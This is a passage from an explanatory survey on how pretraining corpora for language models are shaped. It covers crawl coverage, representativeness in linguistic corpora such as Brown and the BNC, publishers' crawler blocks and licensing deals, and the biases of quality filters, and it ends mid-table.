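The formula has no term for sample size. Suppose that a crawl cannot reach 40 per cent of verdicts, and that 35 per cent of those are "unfair". If 60 per cent of the verdicts it can reach are "unfair", the share among all verdicts is 50 per cent, and the crawl's figure is 10 points too high however many pages it collects. The error disappears only if the crawl can reach every verdict or if those it cannot reach contain the same mix of views, and a researcher cannot tell from the crawl alone whether they do.

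More crawling helps with pages that the crawler misses by chance. Paris and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Common Crawl's data from 2020 to 2025 and estimated that about 40 per cent of domains form a stable core that appears in every crawl. Each crawl catches roughly 78 per cent of the rest. If the misses were independent, three crawls in a row would all miss a given surviving domain outside the core only about 1 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably higher for obscure domains, because Paris and colleagues found signs that the crawler treats some domains outside the core differently from others. Combining many snapshots, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3, should still fill many of these gaps, but neither this nor later filtering can recover pages the crawler never fetches.

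Common Crawl could also crawl more pages each month. Its director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would include more low-ranked pages and more junk. The larger crawl would have a different mix of text, and somebody would still have to decide how much of that text was worth including.

Even a complete crawl would not settle whether to count pages, words, authors or readers. The three-site web has no missing pages, but its share of "unfair" verdicts still ranges from 35 to 78 per cent depending on which of these is counted.

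## Representative and balanced corpora in linguistics

Linguists had to decide how much of each kind of text to put in a collection decades before anyone trained a large language model. They compile corpora to find out how people use a language, and their findings are of little use unless they hold for the language outside the corpus. A corpus is therefore a sample from a target population, such as all the prose printed in one country in one year. Compilers can rarely sample from the whole population, so they pick texts from a list or collection they can access, which statisticians call the sampling frame. For most language models, Common Crawl's archive is the largest part of the sampling frame.

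### The Brown Corpus

The Brown Corpus, an early corpus made for computers, has a narrow target population. Francis and Kucera (1964) explain in the *Brown Corpus Manual* that it covers edited English prose written by native speakers and printed in the United States in 1961. They left out verse, drama and any fiction that was more than half dialogue. The corpus has 500 samples of about 2,000 words each, 1,014,312 words in all. Because the samples are about equally long, a thick book has no more influence than a magazine article.

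Six people drew up the list of categories for the Brown Corpus at a conference at Brown University in February 1963. Each independently gave an opinion on how many samples every category should have. Francis and Kucera averaged the answers and later made a few changes.

| Category | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction and humour | 126 | 25.2% |
| Newspapers and other press | 88 | 17.6% |
| Academic and technical writing | 80 | 16.0% |
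| Essays, biography and memoirs | 75 | 15.0% |
| Popular lore | 48 | 9.6% |
| Skills and hobbies | 36 | 7.2% |
| Government, business and similar documents | 30 | 6.0% |
| Religion | 17 | 3.4% |

Within each category, the compilers used a table of random numbers to pick each publication and the page on which the sample began. For most categories, the sampling frame was the holdings of two libraries in Providence, Rhode Island. Some magazines came from a large second-hand shop in New York. Random selection kept the compilers' tastes out of the choice of pages, but the share of fiction still depended on six people's opinions, and the choice of books was limited to what two libraries had bought.

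Francis and Kucera chose the samples in their corpus to be representative, not to be models of good English. They called the corpus "standard" because they hoped researchers would use the same data for comparisons. Geoffrey Leech and Stig Johansson later built a British corpus to nearly the same plan so that linguists could compare British and American English. A corpus can be a fixed point of comparison without being neutral, and so can a base model.

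### The British National Corpus

The British National Corpus (BNC), compiled in the early 1990s, contains 100 million words. About 90 million are writing and 10 million are speech, although people speak far more than they write. According to the *BNC User Reference Guide*, the compilers agreed that an ideal general corpus would contain a high proportion of speech. But recording and transcribing conversation cost much more than acquiring text already in electronic form, and they could afford only 10 per cent.

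Collecting that 10 per cent took some effort. *Creating the BNC*, the project's account of its methods, describes how a market research firm recruited 124 volunteers in 38 places across the United Kingdom, with equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers from each of four social classes. The volunteers recorded their conversations on a personal stereo for two or three days. These recordings produced 4.2 million words, and another 6.2 million came from events such as lectures, sales demonstrations, sermons and radio phone-ins.

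The compilers had to decide whether the written part should represent the language people produce or the language they receive, which can differ enormously. A thousand words of radio news may reach a million listeners, while the same amount of conversation between two friends reaches one listener at a time. Few people write for publication, so published text is poor evidence of what people write but better evidence of what they read. The compilers wanted to take both into account, and published text, which was also easier to obtain, made up most of the written part.

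They did not follow readership strictly, however, because a few bestsellers would have crowded out everything else. They chose about half the books at random from a catalogue of British books in print. The other half came largely from bestseller lists, literary prizes and records of library loans, with a limit of 120,000 words per author.

The compilers also aimed for fiction and other creative writing to make up 25 per cent of the written part, although catalogues suggested that their share of published output was significantly lower. They wanted to reflect "the influential cultural role of literature and creative writing", which was a judgement about importance that no count of publications could have supplied. The final share was 18.75 per cent.

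### Biber's case against proportional sampling

In *Representativeness in corpus design* (1993), the linguist Douglas Biber argued that a corpus should cover the full range of variation in a language, and that copying the proportions in which people use it would defeat this aim. His argument counts against the view that the BNC's compilers should have corrected the corpus's departures from natural proportions if they had had the money.

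In Biber's method, compilers first define the target population by deciding which texts belong to it and what kinds of text it includes. They then divide it into registers, which are varieties of language used in particular situations, such as conversation, news reports or academic prose, and sample each register separately. This is called stratified sampling. Next they count linguistic features, such as pronouns and passive verbs, in a pilot corpus. If pronoun use varies widely between letters, for example, a handful of letters is not enough. The compilers then revise the design, collect more texts and measure again.

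Biber estimated that a corpus proportional to everyday use would be roughly 90 per cent conversation and 3 per cent letters and notes. The remaining 7 per cent would have to cover news reports, popular magazines, academic prose, fiction, lectures, news broadcasts and unpublished writing. If these seven registers shared it equally, a corpus of 1,000 texts would compare with a stratified one as follows:

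| Register | Texts in a proportional corpus | Texts with equal strata |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 900 | about 111 |
| Letters and notes | 30 | about 111 |
| Each of the seven others | 10 | about 111 |

Suppose a linguist wants to know how often academic writers use the passive, and the rate varies between texts with a standard deviation of 6 per 1,000 words. The typical error of the average is that standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of texts, which comes to 1.9 passives per 1,000 words with 10 texts and 0.6 with 111. Nearly all the texts in the proportional corpus are conversation, so it measures conversation more precisely than most studies need.

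Biber also objected that frequency is a poor guide to importance. Books, newspapers and news broadcasts make up a tiny part of the language people produce, but they influence far more people than a private chat does.

Equal strata also have a drawback, because the overall average no longer describes everyday use. Suppose passives occur once per 1,000 words in conversation and 10 times per 1,000 words in every other register. The average is then 1.9 in the proportional corpus, which reflects everyday use, and 9 in the stratified one. Linguists can accept this because they usually report registers separately, and they can reweight the results if they know the true proportions.

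### Representativeness and balance

Representativeness concerns how well a sample reflects its target population, and balance concerns how much of each category it contains. Linguists disagree about the right amounts, and *Designing and Evaluating Language Corpora*, a 2022 handbook, observes that they define "balance" in contradictory ways. Some might call a corpus balanced if its categories appear in the same proportions as in the population, and others if its categories are equal in size. Sinclair (2004), in *Corpus and Text*, considered representativeness an unsteady notion that corpus designers still cannot avoid.

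A corpus may be balanced in one respect and lopsided in another. The compilers of the British National Corpus (BNC) set targets for subject, medium and date, but not for who wrote the texts. Where the BNC guide identifies the author's sex, texts written only by men total 30.7 million words and those written only by women total 14.6 million. Two thirds of the written words came from publishers in the south of England. The compilers recorded these features but did not use them as quotas, so neither figure shows that they failed at what they set out to do.

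Leech argued in 2007 that representativeness comes in degrees. On that view, compilers can make a corpus more representative without ever making it perfectly so, and they can compare how representative two corpora are. The comparison still requires agreement on which population the corpora are meant to represent.

Others doubted that careful design was worth the cost. The BNC had a budget of more than a million pounds, while the web offered far more text for very little money. Adam Kilgarriff and Gregory Grefenstette argued for using the web as a corpus in 2003. They conceded that it represents only itself, but replied that nobody knew precisely what other corpora represented either. They defined a corpus as a collection of texts that someone studies, and treated its suitability for a given task as a separate question. This is a good defence of using web text as research material, but it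 doesn't support treating the web as a neutral sample of what people think.

The 2022 handbook also ties representativeness to the task. In one chapter, *Corpus Representativeness*, Egbert, Biber and Gray (2022) divide the problem into domain considerations, which determine what texts could belong in the corpus, and distribution considerations, which concern how the linguistic feature under study varies across those texts. A later chapter, *Corpus Design and Representativeness in Practice* (2022), concludes that representativeness depends directly on how well a corpus suits a specific research goal. The same collection of newspapers might therefore be representative for a study of headlines but not for a study of slang.

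### Proposals for language models

Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, apply these ideas to pretraining. They define a variety of language as a population of texts distinguished by who produced them, in what situation and when. Every corpus is a sample from some variety, even if nobody has described it, so every language model is a model of some variety. If they are right, a base model cannot reflect language in general. It can only model a variety its developers chose or whichever one the crawler happened to collect.

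Grieve and colleagues attribute much social bias in language models to a mismatch between the variety of language that developers intend to represent and the one their corpus contains. A corpus meant to represent American English, for example, might consist mostly of text by highly educated, middle-class white people from coastal cities. They propose stratifying training text by dialect and register. They expect this to make models work better for more people and to reduce stereotyping, because more groups would portray themselves. The first expectation is safer, since a model trained on a dialect should predict it better. The second depends on a wider range of dialects bringing a suitably wider range of views, and people who share a dialect often disagree.

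They also accept that a socially balanced corpus would still contain racist text, because some English speakers write it. They propose giving extra weight to groups that have suffered disadvantage or whose worldview society wants to encourage. Somebody would have to choose those worldviews, so the corpus would reflect a judgement about how people should write and would no longer be a sample of how they do write.

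The paper is theoretical, but *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on choosing text by register. The experiments used an English web corpus in which a classifier had labelled each document. The corpus held about 695 billion tokens of informational text such as wikis, 416 billion of opinionated text and 306 billion of machine translation, but only 32 billion of transcribed speech such as interviews. Conversation makes up about 90 per cent of language by Biber's estimate, but it hardly appears in this corpus.

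They then trained small models, with 1.71 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens each. Models trained on the corpus's own mix scored higher on average across nine benchmarks than models trained on any one of the nine main registers alone. Equal mixtures of selected registers did better still. The best mixtures combined instructions, descriptions and opinionated text, and scores fell significantly when the team added discussion forums and speech. The added text may have been harmful in itself or may only have displaced more useful text.

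The ranking depends on what the benchmarks measure. Myntti and colleagues point out that none of them tests poetry, so a model trained on song lyrics was bound to do badly. A developer who followed these scores would leave out the registers closest to everyday talk, regardless of how common or important that talk is.

More recent work trains models on designed corpora after pretraining. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three existing models further on 18 national and regional varieties from the International Corpus of English, which allots a million words to each variety regardless of how many people speak it. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B improved at identifying dialects, from 56.4 to 61.3 per cent, but its score on a set of general language tasks fell from 68.4 to 59.1. The team started with an already fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 4B, which got worse at both. The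 experiment used only about 20 million tokens of new text, so it cannot show how a model would turn out if its whole pretraining corpus had this design.

*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) tests how the ratio of formal to informal text in a Québec French corpus affects what a model learns, rather than looking for one correct balance. The researchers built five versions of the corpus, from entirely formal to entirely informal.

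### How far the precedent holds

Linguists build corpora for a stated purpose, while a general-purpose language model has no purpose that definite. The BNC also had varied planned uses, from dictionaries and language teaching to artificial intelligence, but nearly all of them required a description of British English, so the compilers had a population of texts to represent. People ask a language model for computer code, medical information, poems and opinions on taxes, in many languages, and no single population of texts suits all of these. Where developers have not named a purpose, they tend to use benchmarks as one, as Ettinger and colleagues did when they chose the data mix for Olmo 3.

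A linguist can also correct for a corpus's design afterwards by separating or reweighting the registers. Next-token training fits the model to the proportions in its data, although the overall mix matters less when a prompt makes the register clear.

Stratification transfers well to pretraining data. Ettinger and colleagues could set a quota for each of their 480 bins of web pages, but they had no target population for the quotas to represent. Linguists' practice of recording each text's source would also transfer. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a set of guidelines for dialect data, warns that without such records a corpus taken from social media becomes "a proxy for platform use" instead of evidence about a community.

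*Representativeness, balance and sampling*, a textbook unit in linguistics, advises compilers to choose texts by external criteria, such as who wrote them and for what occasion, and not by the language in them. Compilers who choose by language fix in advance the patterns they hope to discover. The quality classifiers that developers now use to filter pretraining data break this rule by selecting pages for their wording. Developers use them because they want a capable model, not a description of the web, but the resulting corpus is weaker evidence of how people write.

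None of these methods was designed to sample opinions. Biber's test checks whether a corpus covers the variation in grammar and vocabulary, and a corpus could pass it even if every opinion it contained about a tax came from one side. Compilers could add quotas for opinions, but they would first have to decide which opinions count as distinct and how much text each deserves, so the corpus would contain the proportions of opinion they had chosen.

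## How publishers' blocks and licensing deals change the training text

Website owners can also change the proportions of a corpus by withdrawing their text from the pool it is sampled from. Many have done so since 2023, partly because AI crawlers fetch many pages and send few readers back. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports mid-2025 figures from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a site, while OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000 for every visitor those companies sent.

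### How a site refuses

Site owners usually block crawlers with robots.txt, a text file at a standard address on the site. Each rule names a crawler and lists the pages it should not fetch. For example, an owner can allow Google's search crawler but block GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI, or CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl. The convention dates from 1994 and is voluntary, so crawlers can ignore it. Owners also have to know the crawlers' names. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) found in *Consent in Crisis* that 4.5 per cent of sites had blocked names that Anthropic does not recognise as its own, but not the name its crawler uses.

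Terms of service can set finer conditions, such as allowing search engines but not AI training, although most crawlers ignore them. Paywalls block anyone who has not paid from reading the text. Networks such as Cloudflare can refuse a crawler's connection. *Towards an Agent-First Web* says Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default since July 2025. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) says Cloudflare asks the owners of new domains whether they want to block AI crawlers.

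Lawenda explains that European Union law permits text and data mining of lawfully accessible content unless the rightholder has reserved that use "by machine-readable means". The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect such reservations.

Newer standards let site owners refuse particular uses of their content instead of listing crawlers to block. Content Signals, which Cloudflare introduced in 2025, lets owners add a line to robots.txt that refuses AI training but still allows search. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, formed a working group the same year to agree on a common vocabulary for such preferences. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), launched in September 2025 with support from Reddit and Yahoo, lets owners state a price or other licence terms. All of these still depend on crawler operators choosing to comply.

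### How many sites refuse

Longpre and colleagues studied the web domains behind three corpora drawn from Common Crawl: C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens to each corpus, 3,950 distinct domains in all, and a random sample of 10,000 others. They used the Internet Archive to trace each site's robots.txt file and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

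A token counted as restricted if its domain blocked at least one crawler from a group of AI developers and archives. In mid-2023, about 1 per cent of tokens in the three corpora were restricted. By April 2024, the share was 5 to 7 per cent overall and 20 to 33 per cent among the largest domains. For news sites among those largest domains, it rose from 3 to nearly 45 per cent in a year. Terms of service restricted roughly 45 per cent of C4, with a wide margin of error.

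These figures overstate what any one developer would lose by complying. Among C4's largest domains, rules against OpenAI's crawlers covered 25.9 per cent of tokens, while rules against Common Crawl's covered 13.3 per cent.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most visited websites in September 2025. They found that 10.6 per cent blocked GPTBot and 9.5 per cent blocked CCBot. Popular sites blocked crawlers more often, with a quarter of the top thousand blocking GPTBot. Among news outlets, 34.2 per cent blocked GPTBot, compared with only 4 per cent of shopping sites.

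The rate is much lower on the ordinary web. In October 2026, Lawenda crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites, taken from Common Crawl's lists of domains. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70 per cent in Germany to 3.82 per cent in the Czech Republic. Common Crawl does not collect pages from sites that block its crawler, so his lists left out some sites that opt out. By comparing the Slovak list with a random sample from the national domain registry, he estimated that it missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs.

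Default settings from e-commerce platforms and hosting companies produced 78 per cent of the Czech opt-outs and 71 per cent of the Slovak ones, so many of the owners had not made the decision themselves. When a company turned the opt-out on by default, 60 to 95 per cent of its sites had it, compared with at most 2.1 per cent when owners had to switch it on. A single company can therefore withdraw thousands of shops from a country's training text by changing one template.

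### Who leaves

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news outlets. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 per cent of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. These shares were up from 23 and 4.6 per cent in September 2023.

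Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used ratings from the same organisation, and also classified about 15,000 domains by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter. The table shows the share of each group that blocked GPTBot.

| Classified by | Group | Share refusing GPTBot |
|---|---|---|
| Rated factual reporting | High | 55.4% |
| | Mixed | 8.4% |
| | Low | 3.7% |
| Rated political position | Neutral | 58.0% |
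| | Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| | Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| Who shared its links | Both parties in similar numbers | 18.5% |
| | Mostly Democrats | 7.3% |
| | Mostly Republicans | 7.0% |

The gap between reliable and unreliable sites is large enough that it would remain even if a fair number of the labels were wrong. However, both studies use the same organisation's ratings, so they do not independently confirm each other. Popularity explains some of the gap but apparently not all of it.

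The gap also shrinks when researchers test whether sites actually refuse crawlers, instead of relying on what the sites declare. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each home page under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI. For ClaudeBot, 24.8 per cent of reputable sites and 25.6 per cent of misinformation sites refused to serve the page. For Anthropic-AI, 18.0 per cent of reputable sites and 10.2 per cent of misinformation sites refused.

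The evidence of a difference between left and right is weaker. Left-leaning outlets block crawlers almost five times as often as right-leaning ones when raters label the outlets, but about equally often when the labels are based on their audiences. By both methods, sites in the middle block most often. This is likely because many mainstream newspapers sell subscriptions or advertising, while a campaigning site may want its message copied as widely as possible.

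### How withdrawals shift the proportions

If three newspapers each published one of the "fair" pages in the tax example, and two of those newspapers now block the crawler, the share of "unfair" pages rises from 70 to 88 per cent. This happens even though the developer's software and the writers' opinions have not changed.

More generally, suppose a corpus contains text from groups A and B, and that fractions a and b of that text disappear. The ratio of A to B then changes as follows:

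new ratio = old ratio · (1 − a) / (1 − b)

In May 2025, 3.1 per cent of the misinformation sites and 48.3 per cent of the reputable ones blocked CCBot. If every site published the same amount and the crawler obeyed the blocks, they would multiply the ratio of misinformation to reputable news in a new crawl by 0.969 / 0.517, or about 1.9. A crawl that would have held ten reputable articles for every unreliable one would hold about five. The same calculation with the GPTBot figures from the table would raise the ratio of right-leaning to left-leaning text by 19 per cent under the raters' labels and by less than 1 per cent under the audience measure.

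The training text changes gradually, because a block applies only to later crawls. Common Crawl keeps the pages it collected earlier, and developers still use them. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found rules against CCBot in 353,000 robots.txt files from sites represented in a dataset built from Common Crawl, probably because the owners added the rules after the crawl. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated that over 20 per cent of the tokens collected before 2024 in FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, came from domains that blocked Common Crawl by August 2025. A developer who combines many years of snapshots, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3, will therefore still have many old newspaper articles, but fewer recent ones.

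Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked for the shift in FineWeb itself. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of tokens from domains with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7 to 31.0 per cent, a relative increase of 12 per cent. Elsewhere, they report increases of 44 per cent for the right and 55 per cent for the left, using different start and end dates. An increase is plausible, but its size is uncertain. They do not claim that blocking caused the change, and partisan sites may simply have published more.

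### Whether crawlers obey

Such shifts depend on crawlers respecting refusals. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies from 2025 in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl respected them. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites research on a wider range of crawlers, which found that they obeyed strict rules less often than lenient ones. *terms.txt* (2026) recounts that in August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawler to fetch pages from sites that had refused it.

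Some disputes concern pages that a chatbot looks up to answer a question, which need not enter any pretraining corpus. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), researchers set up websites and later blocked crawlers with robots.txt. Many chatbots kept returning the sites' content, perhaps because a search index already held it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that looked-up text can still reach a later model if a developer trains on users' conversations.

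A site that blocks a crawler to avoid training may also disappear from search results, because some crawlers serve several purposes. Such crawlers made more than a third of the crawler requests that Cloudflare could classify (*terms.txt*). Sites that depend on search traffic therefore have a reason not to block them.

### Licences and court rulings

Some of the text that publishers block becomes available again under licence, but only to the developer that pays for it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others. OpenAI had announced partnerships with Axel Springer, which owns Bild, in 2023, and with News Corp, which owns the first three, in 2024. OpenAI and News Corp did not publish the price of their deal, but the Wall Street Journal reported that it could be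 worth more than $250 million over five years.

A licensing deal may let a developer use a publisher's articles only in answers, not for training. Deals that do cover training leave developers with different newspapers in their training text, even if they crawl the same web with the same software. Large publishers are easier to negotiate with than thousands of small ones, so licensing probably restores the biggest blocked titles first.

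US courts have so far given developers only partial guidance. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims. Two days after Alsup's ruling, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria decided in Meta's favour but wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would often be unlawful. Neither trial court's decision binds other judges. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer can buy and scan books without asking their authors, so a book may enter a corpus because it was easy to buy.

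### Whether blocked facts survive elsewhere

Defenders of crawled text could reply that blocking hardly matters, because other sites carry the same facts. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original FineWeb-Edu and on a version without any of the sites that were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025. Removing those sites reduced the number of tokens by 8 per cent.

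After 100 billion tokens of training, the models had almost the same average score on ten general tests, 42.5 for the original corpus and 42.8 for the compliant one. Without one of those tests, the original corpus's model would have been ahead by 0.3 points. Also removing 1,158 news publishers, which held about another 4 per cent of tokens, gave an average of 42.6.

Republication is part of the explanation. Fan and colleagues searched both corpora for long passages that also appeared in New York Times articles. The share of documents with a match fell only from 0.354 to 0.267 per cent after filtering, and many of the remaining matches were republished articles.

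The compliant model was worse, however, at answering questions about facts in tables and lists, and at rejecting claims altered to mislead it. On questions written from New York Times articles, it scored 27.5 per cent, against 28.9 for the original. In a longer training run of 1.7 trillion tokens, restoring blocked medical sites near the end raised scores on biomedical questions from 61.4 to 63.0. The same addition had not helped in the shorter run, so noise may account for some of these differences. Larger models might also respond differently.

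Rare facts are the most exposed to publishers' blocks. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) revises a test made up of obscure factual questions, whose answers might appear on very few websites, according to the paper. To respect publishers' choices, the researchers dropped every question whose reference pages came from a publisher that had opted out of AI training, which cut the test from 2,664 questions to 1,855.

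The training data for Apertus, an open model, excludes pages from sites that block AI crawlers, including pages that Common Crawl collected before the block. This removed more tokens from English than from other languages (*Apertus*, 2025).

The reply is therefore reasonable for widely reported facts, but it does not extend to opinions, which none of these tests measured. A model can learn the rate of a new tax from any site that reports it, but the probability it assigns to the word "unfair" depends on how many of the remaining pages use that word. Campaigning sites that report the rate will often give an opinion of the tax as well.

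### Corpora of open text

A developer can avoid the dispute over consent by using only text that is free to reuse. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 8 terabytes of such text from 30 sources. All of it is in the public domain, where no copyright applies, or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a filtered version. The first beat earlier models of similar size and training length on more than half of the tests, and did especially well on academic knowledge and code.

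The model did worse on tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the corpus has too little text from personal blogs and about hobbies and sports. Patents are its second-largest source, and it also holds research papers, court decisions, US regulations, parliamentary debates and books published before 1929. Copyright law determined much of what was included. Reports by US federal employees are in the public domain from the start, while a newspaper column from the same day can be included only if its copyright owner makes it free to use.

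For *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) assembled about 2 trillion tokens of open text in many languages, including 407 billion tokens of financial, legal and administrative documents. Much of its cultural collection dates from the 19th century or earlier. They found that less than 2 per cent of the pages in FineWeb's 1,000 largest domains overlapped with their corpus.

Old books and newspapers also contain the opinions of their time about women, empire, religion and taxes. Langlais and colleagues filtered the historical text for toxic language and recorded when documents were written. Developers can use those dates to leave out a period, but they have to decide which centuries' opinions a present-day model should learn from.

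## What quality filters and word blocklists remove

A raw web crawl contains spam, error messages and garbled text that few people would want a model to copy. Web pages aren't labeled for quality, so developers estimate it with rules or trained classifiers. These filters also remove ordinary writing, and they remove more of it from some subjects, places and groups of people than from others.

### How each kind of filter works

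The simplest filters are heuristic rules about a page's surface features. Many developers use the rules DeepMind wrote for its language model Gopher, which remove pages that are very short, repeat themselves, contain many symbols or have too few common words such as "the" and "with". Someone has to choose a threshold for each rule. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried two versions of the rules on the same 39.1 billion pages from Common Crawl. The usual version kept 32.6 per cent, and their own kept 87.3 per cent. They had dropped five rules, loosened three others and exempted pages about mathematics, science and code from all the rules, because pages full of formulas often have too few letters to pass. They did not exempt poetry, which often has short lines and repeated refrains.

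A language detector estimates the probability that a page is in English, and the developer removes pages that score below a chosen cutoff. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists a cutoff of 0.5 for LLaMA and 0.99 for C4, which used different detection software. A page that mixes English with another language might pass LLaMA's filter and fail C4's.

Other filters compare pages with a collection of text that the developer considers good. The developer trains a classifier to tell this reference text from random crawled pages, then uses it to score the whole crawl. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score of an ideal classifier as

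s(x) = g(x) / (g(x) + c(x))

Here g(x) is the probability of page x under the reference text, and c(x) is its probability under the crawl. A page scores 0.8 if it is four times as probable under the reference text as under the crawl, and 0.5 if the two probabilities are equal.

The main choice is which text to use as the reference. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had shared. For LLaMA, Meta used pages that Wikipedia cites. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reference for DCLM consisted mostly of conversations with GPT-4. EleutherAI trained its "unfiltered" base model mainly on DCLM, so a fine-tuned model's writing helped determine which web pages that base model learned from.

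Developers can also measure resemblance with perplexity, which is the exponential of a model's average next-token penalty. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. CCNet, a program for cleaning Common Crawl, uses a small model trained only on Wikipedia to sort pages into thirds, from the easiest to predict (low perplexity) to the hardest. Developers who use CCNet then decide how many of the thirds to keep.

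More recent filters use a large language model as a grader. To make FineWeb-Edu, developers used Meta's Llama 3 70B to rate the educational value of a sample of pages. Grading the whole web this way would have been too expensive, so they trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. The developers' instructions to the grader express their idea of educational value, and the grader's training affects how it applies those instructions.

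Other teams have reused the FineWeb-Edu grading instructions. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes a filter for Arabic text, built by giving a grader these instructions both in the original and in Arabic translation. The resulting classifier scored 0.48 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and counts every grade equally. FineWeb-Edu's own classifier had scored 0.50, so both often missed the exact grade. Even so, a model trained on the Arabic pages this filter selected did better on tests than models trained on the alternatives.

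Blocklists and toxicity classifiers are meant to remove offensive text. A blocklist removes any page that contains a listed word. A toxicity classifier estimates how likely people are to find a text insulting, obscene or threatening. Perspective, a widely used classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, was trained on online forum comments that people had labelled. The labels depend on who read the comments, and the language model's developer chooses the score above which text is removed.

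### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

OpenAI did not release the GPT-3 filter, but Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description. They trained a classifier on 240 million words of reference text, drawn equally from Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, and 240 million words from Common Crawl. On text it had not seen, the classifier correctly distinguished reference text from Common Crawl 91.7 per cent of the time.

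To find out whose writing the filter scores highest, the researchers collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools and matched the schools to census data to learn about the writers' circumstances. The sample was not random or representative, because all the schools used the same website template, but it covered every state.

In a sample of 10,000 opinion articles, a quality filter scored articles entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election 35 points higher on average than articles about food, on a scale from 0 to 100. Articles about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower, and articles twice as long scored 9 points higher.

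A regression on 968 schools then estimated the effect of each social factor while holding the others fixed. Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools or from places with a more urban population, more educated adults or more expensive homes. The individual effects were modest. A one-point rise in the average score corresponded to an increase of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with a degree, an increase of 14 percentage points in the urban share of the population, or about a doubling of home values.

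Together the effects can be larger. One school might be in a wholly urban county where 60 per cent of adults have degrees, and another in a wholly rural county where 15 per cent do. If homes near the rural school cost an eighth as much and the school has an eighth as many pupils, the regression predicts a gap of about 14 points. But these factors explain only 14 per cent of the variation in scores between schools (an R-squared of 0.14), which means much of the difference has other causes.

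The filter's scores also did not match other standards of good writing. Gururangan and colleagues used the filter to score about 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference. For essays from an English proficiency exam, the question a candidate answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays tended to score lower than fan fiction. OpenAI did not design the filter to judge factual accuracy or literary merit, but these results are evidence against treating its score as a general measure of quality.

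In linguistics, a language ideology is a set of beliefs, often unspoken, that people use to justify treating some ways of speaking or writing as better than others. Gururangan and colleagues argue that anyone who builds a corpus adopts one, whether they mean to or not. An encyclopedia editor might reasonably prefer encyclopedic prose, but that preference is harder to justify for a corpus meant to show how people write.

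A filter that selects for style can also change the mix of opinions in a corpus if people with different opinions write differently. Suppose the three "fair" pages in the tax example are newspaper columns, and the seven "unfair" pages are two columns and five forum posts full of "I" and "you". A filter that removes the forum posts lowers the share of "unfair" pages from 70 to 40 per cent, even though it ignores what the pages say about the tax. In practice such effects may largely cancel out, since filtering appears to change a corpus's overall political direction very little. School newspapers from Democratic-leaning counties scored higher, but this raw correlation doesn't account for such counties also tending to be more urban and educated.

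### Topics, jobs and regions

*AboutMe* covers a much wider range of writers. Lucy and colleagues found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where the owners describe themselves, and sampled one other page from each site. They used the descriptions to work out each site's subject and, where possible, the owner's occupation and country. They then ran ten filters on the sampled pages, six for quality and four for detecting English.

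For five of the quality filters, they simulated keeping only the top-scoring 10 per cent of pages and, separately, removing only the bottom 10 per cent. If a filter's scores were unrelated to topic, about 10 per cent of each topic's pages would fall into each group. The table shows the topics furthest above that level.

| Text the filter treats as good | Topic kept most often in the top 10% | Topic removed most often in the bottom 10% |
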